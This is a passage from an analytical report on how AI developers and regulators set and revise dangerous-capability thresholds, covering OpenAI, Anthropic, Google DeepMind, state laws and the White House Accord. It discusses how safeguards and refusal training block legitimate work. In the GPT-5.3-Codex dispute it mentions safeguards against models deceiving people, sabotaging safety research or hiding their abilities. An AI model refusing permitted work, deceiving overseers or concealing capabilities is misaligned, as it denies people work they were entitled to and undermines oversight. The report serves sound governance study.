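Google DeepMind tries to act earlier and with less burden. For each of its Critical Capability Levels, it sets a lower alert threshold, meant to warn that a model might reach the full level before the next round of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the full level, consult experts where needed and draw up a response plan.

The 1980 article by Pauker and Kassirer provides a rationale for this arrangement. They derived two thresholds, one above which a doctor should order a test and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without waiting for it. Suppose again that B = 20 and C = 1, and that a further test of a model costs 0.1, catches 80% of models with the ability and clears 80% of those without it. If the developer tests first and guards the model only after a positive result, the expected value is

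0.8 × 20p − 0.2 × (1 − p) − 0.1

Testing the model first is better than doing nothing once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds about 1.9%. Above about 14.6%, guarding it immediately is better than testing first, because the test misses one dangerous model in five, which makes waiting for its result too risky.

| Probability that the model has the ability | Best course in this example |
|---|---|
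| Below about 2% | Do nothing for now |
| About 2% to 15% | Test further, and guard the model if the test is positive |
| Above about 15% | Guard the model without waiting |

An AI developer can apply safeguards to a model while running more tests and lift them afterwards, as OpenAI was free to do with Astra. Because safeguards are reversible, waiting for the results before applying them makes sense mainly when even a few weeks of safeguards would be expensive.

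In a recent example, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level. According to ConductAtlas, a site that archives such documents, Google had tested the model more closely because its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had already reached the same alert threshold. Google kept its existing safeguards active. This finding requires less of Google than a provisional High rating requires of OpenAI, so a false alarm is less burdensome.

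The weakness is that Google DeepMind may raise the alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the main threshold and the risk is acceptable. Outsiders should be suspicious of a change made after the result, although it doesn't alter the main threshold or reclassify any model that has met it. Raising the alert threshold may be sensible if successive models keep triggering the alert, because it no longer distinguishes between them. But each increase narrows the gap between the alert and the main threshold, and the company decides for itself how large that gap needs to be.

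### What precaution costs

Safeguards block some honest users. Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some legitimate questions. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, and would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". Android Central reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* that at launch Astra would review code for security problems but would not build attacks.

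In cybersecurity, restricting a model can also leave systems more exposed to attack, because defenders build attacks to find out which flaws are dangerous and need fixing first. Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from strengthening their systems just as AI-assisted attacks were increasing. Such limits raise C and lower B in the formula. If C, the burden of guarding a model, goes from 1 to 4 and the harm prevented stays at 21, B falls to 17 and the threshold rises from 5% to 19%. Programs that give vetted defenders fuller access lower C again, so they strengthen the case for acting early.

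Acting on low probabilities also produces many false alarms. If a developer acts whenever the probability reaches 5%, then 19 out of 20 models rated at exactly that probability will lack the ability. This is the correct policy under the formula, but people who hear "High" and see nothing happen may pay less attention next time. Altman's wording makes this worse because it presents a precaution as a discovery. The label also becomes less useful when it applies to every model. By February 2026 OpenAI was treating all its recent models as High in biology, so people could no longer use the rating to tell which of them was more dangerous.

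The most serious drawback may be that some provisional ratings never end. OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 the following month, and in September 2026 it was still treating Astra as High in biology "precautionarily". It added that laboratory studies with human participants might still change the conclusion. OpenAI can make a firm finding when it thinks it has enough evidence, as it did when it reported, without such qualifications, that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialized biology model, met the High threshold.

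Astra's biology results show how a rating can perpetuate itself. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests for High. But OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, so that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions won't look incapable.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
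| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Without the adjustment for refusals, Astra would have been above the threshold on two tests instead of three. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training, which made Astra refuse more often. So a provisional rating leads a developer to train its models to refuse, the refusals raise the adjusted scores, and the higher scores support the rating. The adjustment is a sensible precaution because a refusal may hide a correct answer, but it can't establish whether the model has the ability. To find out, OpenAI would need to give the same questions to a version that doesn't refuse, as it did for several of its tests for Critical. OpenAI also suspects that two of the four tests are close to saturation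 and is considering dropping them.

Dangerous capability is harder to establish in biology than in cybersecurity because the direct test would be unethical. Developers can test whether a model can attack a browser by having it try, but no one can ethically run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon, so they have to combine indirect evidence. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says it remains unclear which combination is enough to decide that a model has crossed the threshold. Developers also have little reason to find out once safeguards exist. Keeping the safeguards is fairly cheap, while a laboratory study is slow and expensive, and a company that used one to justify removing protections would face awkward questions.

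### When a provisional rating turns out to be wrong

If the laboratory studies eventually show that ChatGPT Agent could not have given a novice much help, OpenAI's decision would still not be a premature misclassification, because OpenAI never claimed that the model had the ability. It would have applied safeguards that weren't needed, much as a doctor sometimes treats a patient who turns out to be healthy. The rule allows some unnecessary safeguards so that developers miss fewer dangerous models.

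This defense only works if the doubt was large enough when the developer acted. A few mistaken ratings can't show whether it was. If every provisional rating had exactly a 5% chance of being right, and the ratings were independent, 20 ratings would all be wrong about 36% of the time. It would take 59 ratings for the chance of all being wrong to fall below 5%. No developer will have that many resolved cases for a long time, so outsiders have to judge the reasons the developer gave at the time. This would be easier if developers published the probability they had in mind, even as a rough range.

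A precaution can still become a premature misclassification. This happens if a company reports a provisional rating as fact and the model lacks the ability, as would be true of Altman's statement if GPT-5.3-Codex turned out to fall short of High. It also happens, in effect, if a developer keeps the rating after good evidence has ruled out the ability, because the uncertainty that justified acting is gone.

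The opposite risk is that a developer under pressure could lift the rating from a model that did meet the threshold, remove its safeguards, and explain that the rating was only provisional. The best protection is to write down, on the day of the rating, what evidence would justify lifting it and who will collect that evidence.

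## The case for judging all the evidence and revising the definition

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards in May 2025, it expected further testing to show whether the model needed them. Nine months later, the company was still unsure whether some of its models had reached its capability thresholds, and it had begun to blame the thresholds as well as the tests. Supporters of a fourth position generalize from this experience and doubt that any threshold written in advance will fit future models. They therefore want developers to weigh all the evidence, publish a reasoned assessment of the risk, and improve their definitions openly as they learn.

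Anthropic made this case on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's main example is biology. By early 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that a model posed little risk, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity".

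An example with invented numbers shows how a test can become less informative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous ability, and that 95% of models with the ability pass a certain test. If only 10% of models without it pass, a pass raises the probability to about 70%. But if models learn so much textbook biology that 80% of those without the ability pass too, a pass raises it only to about 23%. A failure would lower the probability to about 6%, but by then few new models fail. The developer could keep its old cutoff and know exactly when a model had crossed it, but crossing it would be weak evidence that the model had the dangerous ability.

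To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, a study in which people do real laboratory work instead of answering questions about it. The results were ambiguous as well, especially because stronger models were available by the time the work was finished. A slow trial can still show that the latest model needs safeguards, because if an older model gave people a lot of help, a stronger successor probably would too. But it can hardly show that the latest model doesn't need them, because the successor might be dangerous even if the older model gave little help.

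Anthropic could handle the doubt internally by adding safeguards anyway. But it had also hoped that if a model crossed a threshold, it could use that as evidence to persuade governments and competitors, who might then act as well. A company that admits it doesn't know whether its model has crossed the threshold has a weak case for asking a whole industry to change its practices.

The safeguards were another problem. Anthropic had put the ASL-3 measures in place at reasonable cost, but it doubted it could do the same at higher levels. The research organization RAND describes its top security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy and rewrote the policy instead.

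### What replaced the old promises

Version 2.2 still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language and introduced the split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry.

If a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. The company will also identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and send policymakers recommendations. The policy's advice to the industry is much more demanding. It calls for a strong argument that the model would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require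 security against theft by states.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap now lists public goals, which the company grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. One goal from February 2026 was to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks of its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October. A dated goal like this is easier to check than a promise about a distant capability level, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

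Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must say whether it believes it has crossed any threshold, explain why the benefits justify the risk, and disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time. The reports cover some unreleased models, which can be dangerous even when only employees have access to them.

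Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a model over the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. Since 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements. The trust had not used this power for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

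### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the five months after the rewrite.

| Version | In force from | Threshold for novel weapons | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Model can "significantly help" threat actors | Full rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April | No change announced | AI research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated explicitly |
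| 3.2 | 29 April | No change announced | Trust can request outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | New rules for updates on single models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | No change announced | AI research threshold revised; complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff |

Version 3.4 was still the latest at the end of November. The wording of the threshold for known weapons has stayed the same throughout, so the threshold for novel weapons is the one to follow.

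Under the February definition, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, the definition has required that the model be able to stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to such weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. The model crosses the threshold if it could enable that team to design and deploy a weapon when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

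The May threshold is higher in one respect. A model that sped up every stage of the work without replacing any specialist might have crossed the February threshold, but it would not cross this one. Mowshowitz considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. The May threshold is lower in another respect, because the weapon now only has to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, not far beyond it. The new wording also leaves less room for argument than "significantly help" did, because it gives testers a clearer question and a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

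There is no sign that Anthropic used the change to reclassify a model that had crossed the threshold as one that had not. *Claude Mythos Preview* was the first model it assessed under version 3.0, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the model's system card. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5, then the most capable model it had trained, was also below the threshold, but called this judgment much less clear than those for earlier models. In the August Risk Report, it stopped short of saying that its models could replace the scarce experts and rated the risk low with substantial uncertainty, according to a news item carried by Webull, an online brokerage. It reached the same judgment on Claude Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

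Mythos 5 is the model whose status might depend on the wording. If it can significantly help an expert-backed team but can't replace the rarest specialists, it could be over the February threshold and under the May one. Anthropic's conclusion about scarce experts addresses the May wording. Assessing the model under both wordings would settle whether the difference affects its status.

How a policy treats doubt may matter even more. An unclear judgment might well have counted as a crossing under the 2024 policy, which required a positive case for clearing a model. Version 3.4 has no equivalent rule. It calls for Anthropic to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed, and a company can believe that a model is probably under the line without being able to show it. For Mythos 5, the answer made little practical difference, because Anthropic already treated the model as over the threshold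 for known weapons and guarded it accordingly. A second crossing would mainly have extended those protections to more uses.

### What the Risk Reports have brought out

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering events up to 15 July, has a separate section on the new definition for novel weapons, so the company did not hide the change. The report's most striking disclosure was about known weapons. For eleven months Anthropic had let contractors use its models without the filters for biological weapons, in 133 million exchanges, according to the technology news site The Next Web. The company said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse.

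Anthropic then retrospectively raised its February rating of the risk from known weapons from "very low" to "low", a revision that embarrasses the company. A capability threshold alone would not have revealed the problem, because the models' abilities had not changed and only the protection was missing. Supporters of overall assessments can fairly count this in their favor. But the February assessment was itself an overall assessment, and it was wrong. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap in February. Nobody reading the first report could have known that its rating depended on filters that were partly switched off.

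METR, an outside reviewer, had already challenged another part of the February report, the section on automated research, where Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support that rating. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, though its rules did not yet require any review. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see its assessment of the first version. This is a good model for open revision, though Anthropic still decides what rating to give.

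Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the Risk Reports and now says he was wrong, because Anthropic used them to reveal alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. He is less happy with the ratings. He doesn't think a strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and he was inclined to rate the risk from misaligned models as medium, while Anthropic rated it low. A developer that relies less on thresholds may have fewer definitions to reinterpret, but it can stretch the meaning of a rating like "low" just as easily.

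### The freedom to avoid a crossing

The main objection to this approach is that a developer free to revise a threshold's definition can always avoid crossing the threshold, even without being dishonest. Every definition has flaws, and staff are most likely to notice them when a model comes close to the threshold and they have to apply the definition to an actual case. They can then correct a real flaw, find that the model is under the new threshold, and do the same again a year later. The threshold would then never constrain the developer, even if each revision improved the definition.

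Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI assessment, share part of this worry. They describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. They suggest that it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. They also fear that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

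Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind. It could formally keep the promise but use an existing exception to avoid pausing, which would tempt the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more openness in return. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. A commitment that nobody will keep doesn't protect people and may mislead those who rely on it.

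Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper argued for if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in his own post. GovAI quotes him as calling the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new version. He stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and sees little prospect of sufficient regulation. GovAI also reports a justification based on the risk of misclassification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because doing so could have forced it into very costly measures or a pause.

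This is a strong argument against attaching unrealistic consequences to a threshold, but a much weaker one for changing the definition. A developer can drop a pause that it would never carry out and keep the same definition. Once crossing a threshold has milder consequences, the developer has less reason to avoid it and can more easily keep the definition firm. Version 3.0 had already made the consequences of crossing the novel-weapons threshold fairly mild for Anthropic, yet the company rewrote the definition three months later. That makes it less likely that Anthropic was trying to escape the consequences, but it also means that the reply about promises nobody will keep doesn't explain why the definition had to change, so the rewrite needs a separate justification.

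Anthropic has since shown that it can hold back without a fixed promise. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to do this. The pause supports the case for judgment, and it is fairly expensive for a company that sells access to its models. But a company that pauses at its own discretion can also resume whenever it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt to AI development and says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could help with the problem of a company assessing itself if they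 are free to publish what they find.

### How the revisions hold up

Anthropic's changes differ in how clearly they were announced before the results. Anthropic published version 3.0 before it had declared any model over the higher thresholds, and explained the rewrite at length. Its redefinition of the AI research threshold at the same time is more contentious because a model was already close to that threshold. The May change to the novel-weapons threshold came after Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview but before the August Risk Report. Anthropic dates the change in its public log but does not list the test results that staff had seen when they drafted it, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the change came first.

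The May revision looks acceptable in its effect on models already tested. Anthropic had not declared that any model crossed the old threshold, so the revision did not reverse any such finding. The doubt about Mythos 5 is that it might have crossed the threshold under the old wording. That falls well short of evidence of retrospective misclassification, but it is a good reason to ask for the second assessment.

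The hardest question to answer is whether Anthropic would have made the same changes after the opposite results. Its reasons for version 3.0 mostly suggest that it would have, since saturated tests and slow trials would have been a problem whether its models were dangerous or not. But GovAI notes that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its categories without explaining why. For the novel-weapons threshold, the only reason given in the log is that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic could have given that reason after any result, and for almost any change of wording, so it does little to reassure a skeptic. An example of a model that the old definition would have misjudged, with the direction of the error, would have been much more useful.

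## Thresholds set by law and judged by outsiders

A developer that fixes its thresholds in advance, acts when in doubt or weighs all the evidence is still judging its own models. Supporters of outside control think this is the main problem, and that a company bound by a threshold should neither write it nor decide when a model has met it.

Other dangerous industries already have safety thresholds set by law and judged by outsiders. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. An aircraft maker can't change that limit, so it has to fix any new plane that doesn't meet it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. They point out that a company has strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once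 it has seen the estimate.

Having outsiders define a threshold would stop a developer from rewriting the definition, and having outsiders judge whether a model has crossed it would stop the developer from reinterpreting the evidence. A government could introduce either safeguard without the other. The rules in place in late 2026 provide rather little of either.

### Who writes the thresholds under existing law

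The European Union's AI Act has the clearest example of a threshold that developers did not set. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

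But the threshold of 10^25 operations only determines which developers have to look for dangerous abilities. For the abilities themselves, the EU relies on a Code of Practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, the signatory defines its own tiers, though the Commission can challenge them if they are badly drawn. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must lie above the level that the model has reached.

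The code has at least led companies to write about more risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the European and Californian rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three areas that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it lets each developer set its own thresholds. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with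 a justification. This gives outsiders a dated document to examine, though the law sets no standard for the justification.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. Large developers again write their own frameworks, but they must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As of late 2026, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

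| Rule | Who writes the capability threshold | Who first decides whether a model has met it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer, for four risks named in the code | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
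| White House Accord | Developer | Developer, with an outside auditor checking its controls | None |

Legislators have set compute thresholds, but developers still write the capability thresholds. The state laws mainly turn a company's promises into legal duties, which matters much more if the promises are clear.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A complaint in February 2026 showed how much can depend on the wording of a company's safety framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. The framework called for safeguards to prevent models with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding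 what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, the company had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only if High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests had not demonstrated such autonomy, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed that the model lacked it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

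The timing counts against OpenAI. It published its reading of the rule together with a model that the stricter reading would have held back, and it would hardly have needed the clarification if the model had been below High. The company may still be right about what it originally meant, and an earlier draft or internal memo with the same reading would be strong evidence that it is.

OpenAI also treated doubt about the two abilities in opposite ways. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the ability. For autonomy, it accepted the lack of a demonstration as enough, even though Nolan reports that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had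 applied its cybersecurity rule to autonomy, it might have had to add the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

OpenAI kept the High rating and disputed only what followed from it, so this was not a retrospective misclassification. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Even a ruling against OpenAI would only have held it to a document that it wrote and can change. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the legal minimum as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

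Such a law can also discourage the behavior it is meant to promote. A developer that makes detailed promises is easier to sue than one that makes vague ones. And if a precautionary rating creates the same legal duties as a firm finding, company lawyers may recommend fewer of them. Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what a framework must contain, such as a cutoff and a rule for uncertainty.

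### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees the arrangement. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

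The accord initially set no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By then they will also announce how they plan to introduce the controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, "will aim" to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

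The auditors are due a month before the standards, which is a little odd. An auditor needs something to audit against, and under the accord that will be whatever the company adopts. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor might find that a company tests its models badly, which could be very useful, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report was. But if a company's threshold is too high or too vague, the auditor has no other threshold to apply.

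Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors. The question is still fair, particularly when each company hires its own auditor.

### Compute, capability and risk

A legislator writing a threshold has to choose what to measure. Training compute is the easiest, because a developer can calculate it before training starts and nobody has to argue about elicitation or refusals. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25. With 20 trillion pieces, it needs about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

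However, compute is a weak indicator of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds warns that a compute threshold can overwhelm evaluators with large, harmless models and miss small, dangerous ones. Missing dangerous models becomes more likely as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves each year, an ability that initially took 10^25 operations, right at the threshold, would take 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, an eighth as much. A fixed threshold that starts out overcautious can therefore become lax.

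Capability is a better guide to danger, but developers can measure it only once they have a model to test. A risk threshold, the kind the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy favors, limits the probability and severity of harm, so it accounts for how many people might misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. A regulator could in principle apply one at any stage, but risk estimates are very unreliable.

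| Type of threshold | What it measures | Earliest use | Error it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations used in training | Before training | False alarms about large models at first, and missed small models as methods improve |
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | Once there is a model to test, even a partly trained one | Unneeded safeguards if it ignores how likely misuse is, missed crossings if elicitation is weak |
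| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Any stage in principle, if estimates are good enough | Missed crossings, because developers benefit from low estimates |

Koessler and colleagues would use all three. Compute is used to identify models that should be examined more closely. Capability thresholds trigger the safeguards, and a tolerated level of risk helps decide where to set those thresholds. Compute suits initial screening because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. Missing a model is harder to correct, so the compute threshold has to be fairly low and someone has to keep lowering it.

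### From a tolerated risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues derive a capability threshold in three steps. Someone decides how much risk is tolerable, models how a capability could lead to harm, and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a regulator decides that a new AI model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. A very simple risk model is

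added yearly risk = a × u × d

where a is the number of serious attempts per year by amateurs with access to the model, u is how much the model raises an amateur's chance of making a weapon, and d is the chance that a finished weapon kills over 1,000 people. Assume one attempt every ten years, so a = 0.1, and d = 0.2. The largest tolerable value of u is then

0.001 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. If amateurs succeed 1% of the time without the AI model, the capability threshold is a success rate of 6% with it. Safeguards change the result. If they stop nine out of ten amateurs from getting the model's help, the same limit allows a rise of 50 points among those who do get it, so the developer could release a much more capable model.

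Every capability threshold implies some tolerated level of risk, even if its author hasn't worked it out, and the same calculation can be run backward to find it. On these figures, Karnofsky's proposed tripwire, a 10% chance that an amateur succeeds, would tolerate an added risk of almost 2 in 1,000 a year. Developers mostly ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and neglect how likely it is to do so. Koessler and colleagues think this can make thresholds too strict, though on other assumptions it could make them too lax.

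The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If amateurs make one attempt a year instead of one a decade, it falls from 6% to 1.5%. The lower threshold is also much harder to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 6%, a standard trial would need about 200 people with the model and 200 without it. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 in each group, far more than anyone is likely to recruit for months of laboratory work.

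There is also no agreed figure for tolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which other industries' limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Even under the most lenient limit, the model in the example would be allowed to raise an amateur's success rate only from 1% to 1.005%. No trial could detect that increase, so a regulator would in practice have to require safeguards on any model that might help at all. A limit for a road tunnel may be a poor guide to a technology with worldwide uses and much larger benefits. But a government that wanted a looser limit for AI would have to defend it in public, which seems better than leaving the limit implicit in a company's choice of test.

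Another difficulty is the baseline against which risk is measured. If developers count only the risk that their own models add to those already on the market, each can excuse its model by pointing to its rivals' models. Outcome thresholds, a newer type described by the Frontier Model Forum, have a similar weakness because they depend on whether a model could "uniquely" enable a particular kind of attack. A regulator can set one baseline for everyone, such as a world without recent AI models.

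Because risk estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They also suggest asking different experts for estimates on different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. An expert who sees only one stage can't easily manipulate the final estimate.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all developers accept common limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recommended perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. OpenAI also published its own models' scores for the first time,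 on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

Under the proposal, developers would promise not to pass agreed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models' behavior. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

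Shared limits would make a fixed threshold easier to keep, because a developer that stopped would know that others had to stop too. They would also prevent any single company from rewriting a threshold to suit its latest model. But the companies would still write the rules together, and they might all want to loosen them at the same time. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date, and OpenAI describes the limits as "evolving". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh criticism of an opening proposal, but no one can determine whether a model has crossed a limit until the limit has a number.

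Perplexity is a better measure than compute because it reflects better training methods as well as more hardware. But Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. A perplexity threshold set just beyond GPT-4 might have missed all of that progress. Scores also depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces, so it is hard to compare companies. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity highly useful and wants every developer to publish it, at first mainly to show how each company's own models change. That seems a sensible use for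 it, but perplexity would miss too much to be the only trigger for safeguards.

### What regulators know and how fast they can act

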